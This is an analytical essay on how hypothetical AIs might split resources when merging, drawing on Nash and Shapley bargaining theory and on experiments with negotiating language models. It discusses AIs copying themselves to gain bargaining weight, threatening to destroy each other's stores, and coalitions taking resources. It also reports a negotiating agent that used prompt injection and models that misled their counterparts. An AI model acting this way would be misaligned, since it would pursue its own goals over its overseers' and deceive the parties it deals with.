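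The AIs could count only the members that existed before some date, but each would have a reason to make copies before then. They could instead base the weights on resources, which are harder to multiply. If each AI brought 40 units of energy and the exponents in Nash's rule were proportional to these contributions, the successor of B and C would have an exponent of 2/3 and get 80 units. Copies of A would have to share A's exponent of 1/3. Neither merging nor copying would then change the split, though the AIs would still have to agree on what counts as a resource.

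### What each AI adds

So far, every AI has had a veto. Suppose instead that any two could defeat the third and take all 120 units without destroying anything. Game theorists call a group that acts together a *coalition* and the total it can secure its *worth*, written v. Here v is 0 for a single AI and 120 for any pair or for all three together.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines that the parties arrive one at a time in a random order. Each gets the amount that its arrival adds to the worth of the group, averaged over all possible orders. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, give the formula. For n parties, party i's value is the sum, over every coalition S that includes i, of

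[(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where |S| is the number of members in S. In the example, an AI adds 120 units if it arrives second and nothing if it arrives first or third. It arrives second in two of the six possible orders, so each AI's value is 40.

Each AI also gets 40 when every AI has a veto, but merging early has opposite effects in the two cases. The table gives the Shapley values of A, B and C.

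| Who has to cooperate to get the 120 units | All bargain separately | B and C merge first |
|---|---|---|
| All three AIs | (40, 40, 40) | (60, 30, 30) |
| Any two AIs | (40, 40, 40) | (0, 60, 60) |
| A and at least one other | (80, 20, 20) | (60, 30, 30) |

*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) explains the pattern. Two parties gain by merging if the presence of others makes them less complementary, and lose if it makes them more complementary. When any two AIs can win, B and C need each other if A is absent, but if A is present, either could win with A instead. B and C therefore gain by merging, because they stop competing for A's support. When all three have to agree, B and C can do nothing without A, but once A is willing, each needs the other to win, so they lose by merging.

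Vidal-Puga discusses a case in which the effect of two parties bargaining as one depends on their information. If they can rely on what they tell each other, bargaining as one raises each party's expected payoff from about 1.22 to 1.25. If they have reasons to mislead each other, they produce less as a pair, and bargaining as one lowers the payoff from about 1.135 to 1.125. Letting the pair make as many proposals as two separate parties would instead raise it to 1.167.

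An AI can also lose by copying itself. If A and B need each other to produce 120 units, they get 60 each. If B makes a copy that can do the same job, A needs only one of the two, so A gets 80 and B and its copy get 40 between them. Kohlberg and Neyman work out the general case, in which one party can grant a single licence to any of n equally good applicants. With nine applicants and a licence worth 120, the party that grants it gets 108.

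### Contests between coalitions

A coalition's worth can also depend on what outsiders do to it. Shapley's original method uses the most that a coalition can guarantee itself if everyone else does their worst, whatever that costs them. Harsanyi's method instead has each coalition compete with everyone outside it, and Kohlberg and Neyman found a simple formula for the result. They define

δ(S) = the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee over everyone outside S

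A party's value is calculated by averaging δ over all the coalitions of each size that include the party, then averaging the results across sizes. With two parties, this gives the CoCo value.

When any two AIs can take everything, a single AI has a δ of −120, and a pair or the whole group has a δ of 120. Each AI's value is therefore (−120 + 120 + 120)/3 = 40. If A and B could also destroy 30 staples that C has stored elsewhere, without losing anything themselves, their δ as a pair would rise to 150. A and B would then get 45 each and C would get 30, which is 10 less than before, even though A and B would never carry out the threat.

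If A and B would lose 30 units by destroying the staples, doing so wouldn't increase their lead over C, and each AI would get 40 again. Shapley's original method would still give C only 30.

A party that can't act may still end up giving part of its payoff to others. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two parties each choose between two options, and a third has no choice to make but shares in the result. All three get 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. The third party ends up with about 1.56 and the other two with about 2.22 each, because it gives up part of its payoff to keep them from spoiling an outcome that they also want. Without the third party, they would get 2 each.

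Their results also show that an AI with a veto would gain by splitting in two if both halves had to approve, but lose if approval from either were enough. One official who can block a large number of projects gets a quarter of the projects' total value. Two officials together get about 42% if both must approve, and about 8% if either can approve alone.

### Coalition threats as limits

In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) measure each individual's gain over its fallback, as Nash did. They use what a coalition could get to rule out deals that a smaller group would leave, rather than subtracting it too. Of the remaining deals, their rule picks the one with the largest product of individual gains. A group that left would divide its own gains by the same rule.

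If any two of the three AIs can take all 120 units of energy, a pair that left the deal would get 60 each. A deal therefore holds only if at least two AIs get 60 or more, which leaves nothing for the third. Any of the three could be the one left out. The Shapley value would instead give each AI 40. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the energy, a pair that left would get 48 each, so the deal gives two AIs 48 and the third 24. If fighting would destroy more than a third, a pair that left would get less than 40 each, so all three get 40.

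The Shapley value and Vohra and Ray's rule give very different splits when only B and C could leave together. Suppose they could take 96 units, while A could get nothing with either of them alone. The Shapley value gives B and C 56 each and A 8. Under Vohra and Ray's rule, giving 48 to either B or C is enough to stop that AI from leaving, so A and the other AI get 36 each. If B and C could take only 72 units, they would get 36 each by leaving, which is less than the 40 each would get from an equal split. That threat therefore doesn't affect the split under Vohra and Ray's rule, and all three get 40, but it still reduces A's share to 16 under the Shapley value.

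This rule extends to groups the idea that an outside option matters only if someone would use it. The experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton supported that idea. But the rule doesn't determine which of several identical AIs gets less, so they would need a convention or a lottery.

It also relies on Vohra and Ray's assumption that a pair that breaks away will divide its gains equally. Without that assumption, at a split of 48, 48 and 24, the AI with 24 could offer one of the others 60 of the 96 units that the two could take together and keep 36, and both would gain. AIs that can bind themselves to an unequal split could make this offer believable. If every pair could do this, no deal would be safe, because satisfying all three pairs would take 144 units and there are only 120.

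### The order of mergers

AIs may find it easier to merge two at a time. Gul's *Bargaining Foundations of Shapley Value* (1989) studied a similar process. As McQuillin and Sugden describe it, two parties are picked at random, and one of them can offer to buy the other out. If the other accepts, it takes the payment and leaves, and the buyer controls the resources of both. In a merger, the payment could be a promise that the successor will spend a certain amount on the seller's goal.

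Suppose any two AIs can win, and B gets to make C an offer. C expects 40 units if it waits, so B promises it 40. Together they can defeat A, so B keeps 80 and A gets nothing. Before the AIs know their roles, each is equally likely to make the offer, accept it or be left out, so each expects (80 + 40 + 0)/3 = 40 units. The chain of mergers therefore gives each AI its Shapley value on average, but the successor's division between A, B and C is (0, 80, 40), much more unequal than the (40, 40, 40) of a joint merger.

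Gul's main theorem was that in efficient equilibria, expected payoffs approach the Shapley value as the time between rounds shrinks. *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement* (Hart and Levy, 1999) found that efficiency isn't enough to guarantee this, because some meetings may end without a deal. McQuillin and Sugden added a deadline and required all mergers to finish before anyone produces anything. They proved that every equilibrium then comes close to the Shapley value if there are enough rounds and no merger between two parties benefits an outsider.

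When all three AIs have a veto, that condition fails, because a merger between B and C raises A's payoff from 40 to 60. Each AI would therefore like the other two to merge first. In McQuillin and Sugden's model, nobody would merge until only two rounds remained, when further delay would leave everyone with nothing. So an AI should hurry to join the first merger if two AIs can proceed without the third, and wait if all three must consent.

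An AI may also prefer to stay out if it benefits from what the others do together. Vohra and Ray give an example of three identical countries that can cut pollution. If all three cooperate, each gets 3.46. If one leaves and the other two go on cooperating, it gets 3.50 and they get 2.89 each. The two still do better than the 2.67 each would get if all cooperation ended, so they stay together. The full agreement fails because it can't give all three countries 3.50.

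Their example of three identical firms that could form a cartel has the opposite result. Suppose each firm earns 12 in the full cartel. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would earn 16 and they would earn 8 each. But the two would earn 9 each if all three firms competed, so they would split up. The firm that left would then also earn 9, which is less than 12, so no firm leaves. Before refusing a joint merger, an AI would have to predict whether the others would still merge without it.

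## Which language models gain more when they bargain with each other

Most of the theories so far assume that the parties bargain equally well, but two AIs from different developers may not. Several research groups have measured how well language models negotiate with each other. In these experiments, researchers prompt the models to divide money or items. The models don't merge, and they lose nothing of their own if they bargain badly. The results can therefore show which models get better terms, and partly why, but not which weights two AIs would accept when handing over all their resources. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

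### Stronger models take more from weaker ones

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided together which public projects to fund. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. More capable models increased the total that the players gained, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably get it better terms. When the players' interests were strongly opposed, results no longer rose steadily with capability.

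An earlier version of this paper, a Princeton senior thesis with the same title, used the Nash solution to judge fairness in two of the three games. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation when agents divided items or negotiated diplomatic agreements. But the later paper found that treaty bargaining handled unequal players best, so this result may depend on the details of the game.

Models that differ in capability also differ in other ways, so comparing 30 of them can't fully isolate the cause of a pattern. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer because it assigned models at random. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and a Claude agent that bought and sold personal belongings for them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting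 the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the price difference could come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

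The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Two more studies found that size helps. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, though the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a game in which two agents claim items without talking and lose out if their claims clash. The larger of two OpenAI models earned more for itself and left both sides better off. More reasoning didn't help in this game either.

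### Delay, patience and deals that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared the bargaining of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with what game theory predicts for rational bargainers. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they don't agree. Each round of delay shrinks their payoffs, at rates given in both prompts. The models played 9,840 negotiations.

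When each model played against a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time. Before accounting for delay, they secured 95.4% of the available surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. They lost between 21% and 34% of the surplus to delay, depending on how quickly their payoffs shrank. The shrinkage was severe, at 10% to 60% per round, and AIs that can exchange offers in seconds might lose much less.

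Weaker models also accepted deals that lost them money, despite instructions not to. In the lowest of three capability tiers, 19.2% of negotiations ended this way, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Two older models that don't reason before answering accepted most of these deals. The buyer usually agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. An AI that makes such mistakes might accept a merger that leaves it worse off than its fallback would.

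The patience stated in the prompts strongly affected the split, in the direction that Rubinstein's theory predicts. Buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when the seller was much less patient, and 40.2% when the buyers were. The theoretical benchmarks were about 91% and 13%, so the models split the surplus much more equally than rational bargainers would.

Liang and Xu analyzed four factors (patience, capability tier, who made the first offer and the buyer's level of demand), which together explained only 15.4% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. The analysis didn't include the provider as a factor.

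The prompt also set each agent's patience, so a firm could tell its agent to bargain as if delay cost more or less than it really does. When delay really cost the seller 30% per round, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if their prompts put the cost at 10%, which fits Rubinstein's theory. But when delay really cost the buyer 10%, five of the nine did better as buyers if their prompts overstated the cost. In both cases, the other agent's prompt presented the false figure as a fact, whereas merging AIs would have reason to ask for proof of each other's patience.

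### Differences between providers

The three providers' models also divided the surplus differently when they played against copies of themselves. On average, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures show which role a model tends to favour, but not how well it bargains, because the same model is on both sides. Comparing bargaining strength requires different models to play each other in both roles. The table gives the first model's share of the surplus in Liang and Xu's tests.

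| Pairing | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 64.8% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 54% |

In the first pairing, both models come from OpenAI, and the more capable one got the larger share, partly because it held out longer as a seller. The other three pairings match the providers' flagship models against each other. Google's beat both of the others, and Alibaba's lost to both. The gap between Google's and Alibaba's models was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's stronger and weaker ones.

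Liang and Xu conclude that capability doesn't determine who gains when the models come from different providers. In support of this, all three flagships found nearly all the available surplus when they played against copies of themselves, so they were about equally good at reaching efficient deals. But with only one flagship from each provider, we can't tell whether the differences belong to the providers or just to those three models. The ordering of the providers doesn't depend on persuasive language, since it stayed the same when agents could exchange only numbers.

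Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) also found distinct bargaining styles in *The Illusion of Rationality*. Six models haggled over a price, each playing 120 games as a buyer and 120 as a seller. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two have similar scores on general tests. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared four models with people and found that negotiating ability did not improve with better models.

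These findings are compatible with the effect of capability. Zhang and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability, while Anthropic and Liang and Xu compared stronger and weaker models from the same developer. In both kinds of comparison, the more capable model usually gained. When models of similar ability come from different developers, habits such as the size of a model's opening demand can matter more. A merger between rival developers' best systems would be such a case, so their scores on general tests might be a poor guide to which would get better terms.

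### Instructions and style

Developers can also change how an agent bargains without changing the model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times over furniture prices, rental contracts and job offers.

Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth did better overall because they reached more deals. When a deal was reached, though, warm agents earned fewer points in the rental and job negotiations, while dominant agents claimed more in every type of negotiation. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. However, Jared Curhan,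 one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

These results are correlations, and people who asked for warmth might also have written better instructions in other ways. In Project Deal, asking for aggressive bargaining had no significant effect on whether items sold or on their prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they set. But the market was small and among colleagues, and a remark in a short interview is a much weaker intervention than a prompt tested and revised for a competition.

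One of the agents that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, a message that another model mistakes for an instruction it should follow. It asked its opponents to list their offers, from opening to final, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. But opponents rated this agent very poorly, which hurt its overall position in the competition. If A or B could trick the other into revealing the truth, many of the lies they might tell about their fallbacks would be pointless.

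Better preparation can narrow the gap between weak and strong negotiators. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models a procedure for tracking what both sides want and planning each round, then had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. The procedure raised Claude Opus 4.5's score for joint gains from 0.80 to 0.90, but GPT-5's only from 0.96 to 0.97. Pairs of business-school students averaged 0.87. Because these scores measure the two sides' combined gains, they don't show whether the procedure would help a weaker model get a larger share against a stronger one.

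### Knowing what the other side wants

An AI that knows the other's goals should be able to get better terms, for example by giving up things it hardly values in return for things it wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that all ran on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The agents negotiated the price, colour, warranty and seven other terms of a car sale. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

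The agents usually described those priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but knowing them didn't reliably help. On a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal, sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side had a list. When only the seller had one, the seller's average fell to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Sellers tended to give up what buyers wanted without getting enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This didn't bring deals closer to the frontier, and when both agents had lists, it raised the rate of failed talks from 13% to 20%.

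The final price depended much more on the first price an agent proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Ríos and colleagues found a similar pattern when models played against themselves. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with very different costs often opened at the same round number, 50. Bold opening offers may therefore explain some of what looks like skill. In Liang and Xu's tests, Gemini-3-Pro, the most successful of the flagships, claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer.

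Under Nash's rule, the opening offer shouldn't affect the outcome. But if A and B bargained like these models, one could gain an advantage just by making the first offer.

### Skill as a form of power

These experiments suggest that an AI could get better terms by bargaining better, even if its fallback, threats and patience gave it no advantage. In Nash's framework, greater bargaining skill would act like a larger exponent. GPT-5.2's average share of 59% against GPT-5-mini corresponds roughly to an exponent of 0.59.

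Suppose A had the same advantage over B, and both fallbacks were zero. The outcome would still be (60, 80), but the ratio of A's weight to B's would rise from 1.33 to about 1.9. If region 2 turned out to yield 50 clips instead of 40, the successor would then make only clips, and B would get nothing. With a ratio of 1.33, it would have kept making tacks in region 2. Being the weaker negotiator could therefore hurt B long after the talks ended, even though the agreed outcome looked the same.

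Project Deal suggests that B may find such a disadvantage hard to notice. B could look for A's weapons, but it might not realise that a better negotiator would have got it a higher weight. But bargaining skill may be easier to borrow than military strength. B could have a more capable model bargain for it, provided B trusted that model to pursue B's goal.

The AIs could also avoid haggling by agreeing on a rule and calculating the outcome from their utilities and fallbacks. A would give up its advantage in haggling, although it might still use its skill to argue for a rule that suited it. But A could gain from the agreement if haggling was slow enough. If delay used up a fifth of the surplus, 59% of the rest would be about 47% of the original surplus, less than the 50% A would get from an immediate equal split.

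## Whether fallbacks, vetoes and equal splits govern deals between language models

An agreed rule such as Nash's would give A and B a different deal if either side's fallback changed. Language models that haggle instead may not respond to that change. Researchers have tested this by changing what each side could get without a deal, who could block a deal, and who had the last word on the price.

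### Alternatives and time pressure

*LLM Rationalis?* compared how models and people bargained over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically agreed on $230,000, halfway between the limits. Four small OpenAI models, now replaced by newer ones, bargained with copies of themselves and reached median prices between $225,000 and $228,500. The models acting as sellers often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against instructions, which may be why so many sales closed at or near it.

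The models then played six versions with different bargaining positions. A strong side had a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure, and a weak side had the reverse. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars when the models also had background information about the house.

| Position | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
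| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Two of the models hardly responded to leverage. With o4-mini, weak sellers got higher prices than strong ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, strong buyers paid less than weak ones, but without the background information the median price was $225,000 in every version.

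Suppose a strong seller could get $229,000 elsewhere. Nash's rule would raise the price from $230,000 to $232,000. In Rubinstein's model the alternative would make no difference, because the seller already expects more than $229,000. The experiment can't separate the two theories because it changed alternatives and time pressure together. But less time pressure should help a side in Rubinstein's model too, so the results fit neither theory. People played only the original version, so they might have ignored leverage as well. Models don't always ignore it, since in Liang and Xu's negotiations the stated cost of delay moved the split in the expected direction.

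Newer models came closer to an even split. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, traded cheap goods such as rice and soap. As a fallback, each side could trade on the open market at a price drawn at random for each negotiation. In each round, both sides named a price, and if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. When both sides knew both fallbacks, buyers got between 50% and 56% of the gain on average, depending on the model.

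That is close to the Nash solution, but it isn't evidence for Nash's rule over the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian rules. Both sides measured their gains in dollars, so those rules also give each side half. The averages also don't prove that prices depended on the fallbacks. The two fallbacks came from equally wide ranges on either side of a middle price, so agents that always traded at that price would also have split the gain evenly on average.

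When only one side knew the other's fallback, that side did worse, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. Informed sellers got between 28% and 42% of the gain, and informed buyers between 32% and 37%. The informed agents usually misled the other side about their own limits, but then conceded towards the other side's ambitious opening price. If A and B bargained this way, A could lose by discovering B's fallback while keeping its own hidden.

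Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents to make as much money as possible. These agents got better deals and became less honest. Training a buyer and a seller together made them more aggressive, which favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains instead of leading to an even split. Models' tendency to split evenly may therefore come from ordinary training, and further training for profit could remove it.

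### What a veto protects

A veto should prevent any deal that leaves a party below its fallback. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with three copies of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, each representing a different group. One representative requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. A single "no" gave every group its fallback. These were the payoffs in one game:

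| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

The requester voted against the offer because its group would have lost 9 points, so everyone got the fallback. The offered plan has the highest total, so a successor that added up the points would have chosen it. Nash's rule would choose the requested plan, which has the largest product of gains (10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880). A proposer that foresaw the veto and cared only about its own group would have offered the other compromise.

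Ali ran 60 games with this structure. The requester always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer usually offered one that would hurt the requester's group. Only 6 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When Ali gave a second copy of each proposer the same information plus the number of groups that would gain from each plan, the number of such deals rose to 31. Across both versions, voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requester rejected all 83 that would have hurt its group.

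The voters' perfect record is less impressive because Ali chose this model partly for having rejected every losing offer in a preliminary test, and because voters saw their own payoffs from the offer and the fallback side by side. The proposers' failures are more informative. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time. Even with the counts, proposers did only about as well as chance. Of their 31 successful offers, 17 were the plan requested and 14 were the compromise that gave their own group a higher payoff.

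In these games, each group's fallback set the minimum it would accept, as the bargaining theories require, but didn't lead the proposer to offer a deal above that minimum. A veto would protect B from a merger on terms worse than its fallback, but A might still offer such terms, and the merger would then fail.

In an earlier set of 12 games with conflicting interests, which GPT-4.1 played in two versions each, majority votes passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left a group worse off than its fallback. Unanimous votes passed only two offers, both of which benefited everyone. This fits coalition theories, in which a party is vulnerable once any two others can decide without it.

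### The last word on the price

An AI might have to spend resources on a merger before the terms are final, for example by rebuilding its factories to suit the successor. The other side can then offer terms that don't cover that spending, a danger economists call *hold-up*. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could pay $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wanted it. The table shows how often sellers adapted the product under four arrangements, compared with people in an earlier laboratory experiment.

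| Arrangement | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
| The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer can buy at $15,000, or there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| The buyer can buy at $15,000 or offer another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The models did exactly what game theory predicts for parties that care only about profit. Removing the instruction to maximise profit changed none of the investment decisions in the three arrangements where Yao and colleagues tried it. When new numbers meant that the buyer would pay the agreed price even for an unadapted product, no seller adapted it, so the models were not just repeating a textbook answer.

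The lack of investment doesn't by itself rule out a norm of equal splits. An equal split of the adapted product's value would have given the seller $11,000, or $3,000 after subtracting the cost of adapting it, which is less than the $5,000 the seller would have got without adapting it. The buyers' offers are better evidence against such a norm. When Yao and colleagues asked buyers what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000, none offered more than $1,000. Telling both sides that $15,000 was a commonly quoted price might have given them a focal point, but no seller adapted the product then either, because a buyer who has the final say doesn't need a focal point.

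In a separate test of bargaining power, language models played the buyer, who made the investment, and a simple program played the seller. When the program named the price, Opus and Sol invested nothing, because the program would take almost the entire value. When they named the price themselves, they always chose an investment that maximised their profit. They made no mistakes in 768 decisions. Two smaller models often failed to benefit fully from naming the price. Given only the rules, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of $89,000 of a possible $137,000 when it could name the price, mostly by offering the program far more than necessary. Explaining how the program would respond reduced the loss to $37,000.

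These results suggest that the terms depend on what each side can do if the other refuses. Fairness had no visible effect. An AI that adapts itself to a merger before the weights are binding could therefore lose the effort it put into adapting. An agreement on the weights would protect it only if the other side couldn't reopen the terms.

### Fair offers and generous ones

Older models claimed much less for themselves when they made the first offer. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, play the ultimatum game with 100 units. On average, proposers offered 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. Responders accepted 93% of offers in English and 87% in Punjabi. The rules and incentives were the same, so theories based only on payoffs can't explain the difference. It looks more like a convention that the models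 learned from text, and AIs that learned from different text could bring different conventions to a merger.

Newer models might explain the contrast with the hold-up study, but the set-ups also differ. The ultimatum players divided a common pool and could exchange further offers, while the buyers in the hold-up study set a price in a business deal.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that people and models followed different norms in a trading game. Groups of three exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. The 216 human participants tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, although an equal number of chips seldom meant an equal gain. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and more often proposed trades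 that would lose them money. A third kind of player, a program that estimated the others' valuations and maximised its own expected gain, asked for more than it offered, and other players often refused its offers.

In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible joint gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%, so their totals were similar despite the difference in style. Groups of the calculating programs did best, with 74% to 80% across versions. The human trades support the view that conventions matter, since the players could count chips but couldn't see each other's valuations. The models' generosity is harder to explain with any of the theories. It worked because the other players were equally generous. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, and a generous model might do badly against the calculating program.

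### Whether models see the same focal points

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compared models with people on questions from experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which participants tried to choose the same answer as a partner without communicating. The seven open-weight models in the main comparison were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

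Models tended to choose central options on the Nottingham questions, while people drew on a wider range of clues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above. Asking for the most noticeable option had little effect, and longer reasoning didn't help. One model often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on the list, which couldn't help it coordinate because the order varied at random. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group, so focal points may work less well between AIs from rival developers.

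A shared preference for the middle could still help A and B agree. If A held out for (66.7, 66.7) and B for (60, 80), both might see the halfway point, about (63.3, 73.3), as the obvious compromise. It lies on the frontier, so they would waste nothing by choosing it.

The larger OpenAI model did well in the game of claiming items without talking, with results close to those of a simple program that gives each item to the nearer player. People also used nearness as a clue in the disc experiments that Isoni and colleagues describe. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is less favourable, reporting that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. But most of the studies behind this conclusion used models without extended reasoning, and the survey notes that newer reasoning models complicate it.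 In the hold-up study, for example, they were not cooperative at all.

### Threats between models

The CoCo value predicts that a threat is worth half the net damage it would do. No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying the damage and measuring how two models divide a surplus, but there is some evidence on whether threats work at all.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They suggest this is because pointless threats are rare in training text. If somebody threatens to bake extremely salty bread, there is probably a reason to think the other person minds. Other models seemed inclined never to give in. Neither habit fits Nash's theory, in which the response should depend on how much carrying out the threat would harm each side.

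*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had agents negotiate a meeting time. Agents that made threats often got their preferred slot, but threats also often led to no deal.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and 86% of the 21 games ended in a knockout. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said.

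In Nash's model, the two sides would have reached a deal first. But that model has an umpire, whereas the announcements in Payne's simulation were not binding. Deadlines also changed who won. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. If A and B behaved like these models, a deadline for the merger could matter more than either side's weapons.
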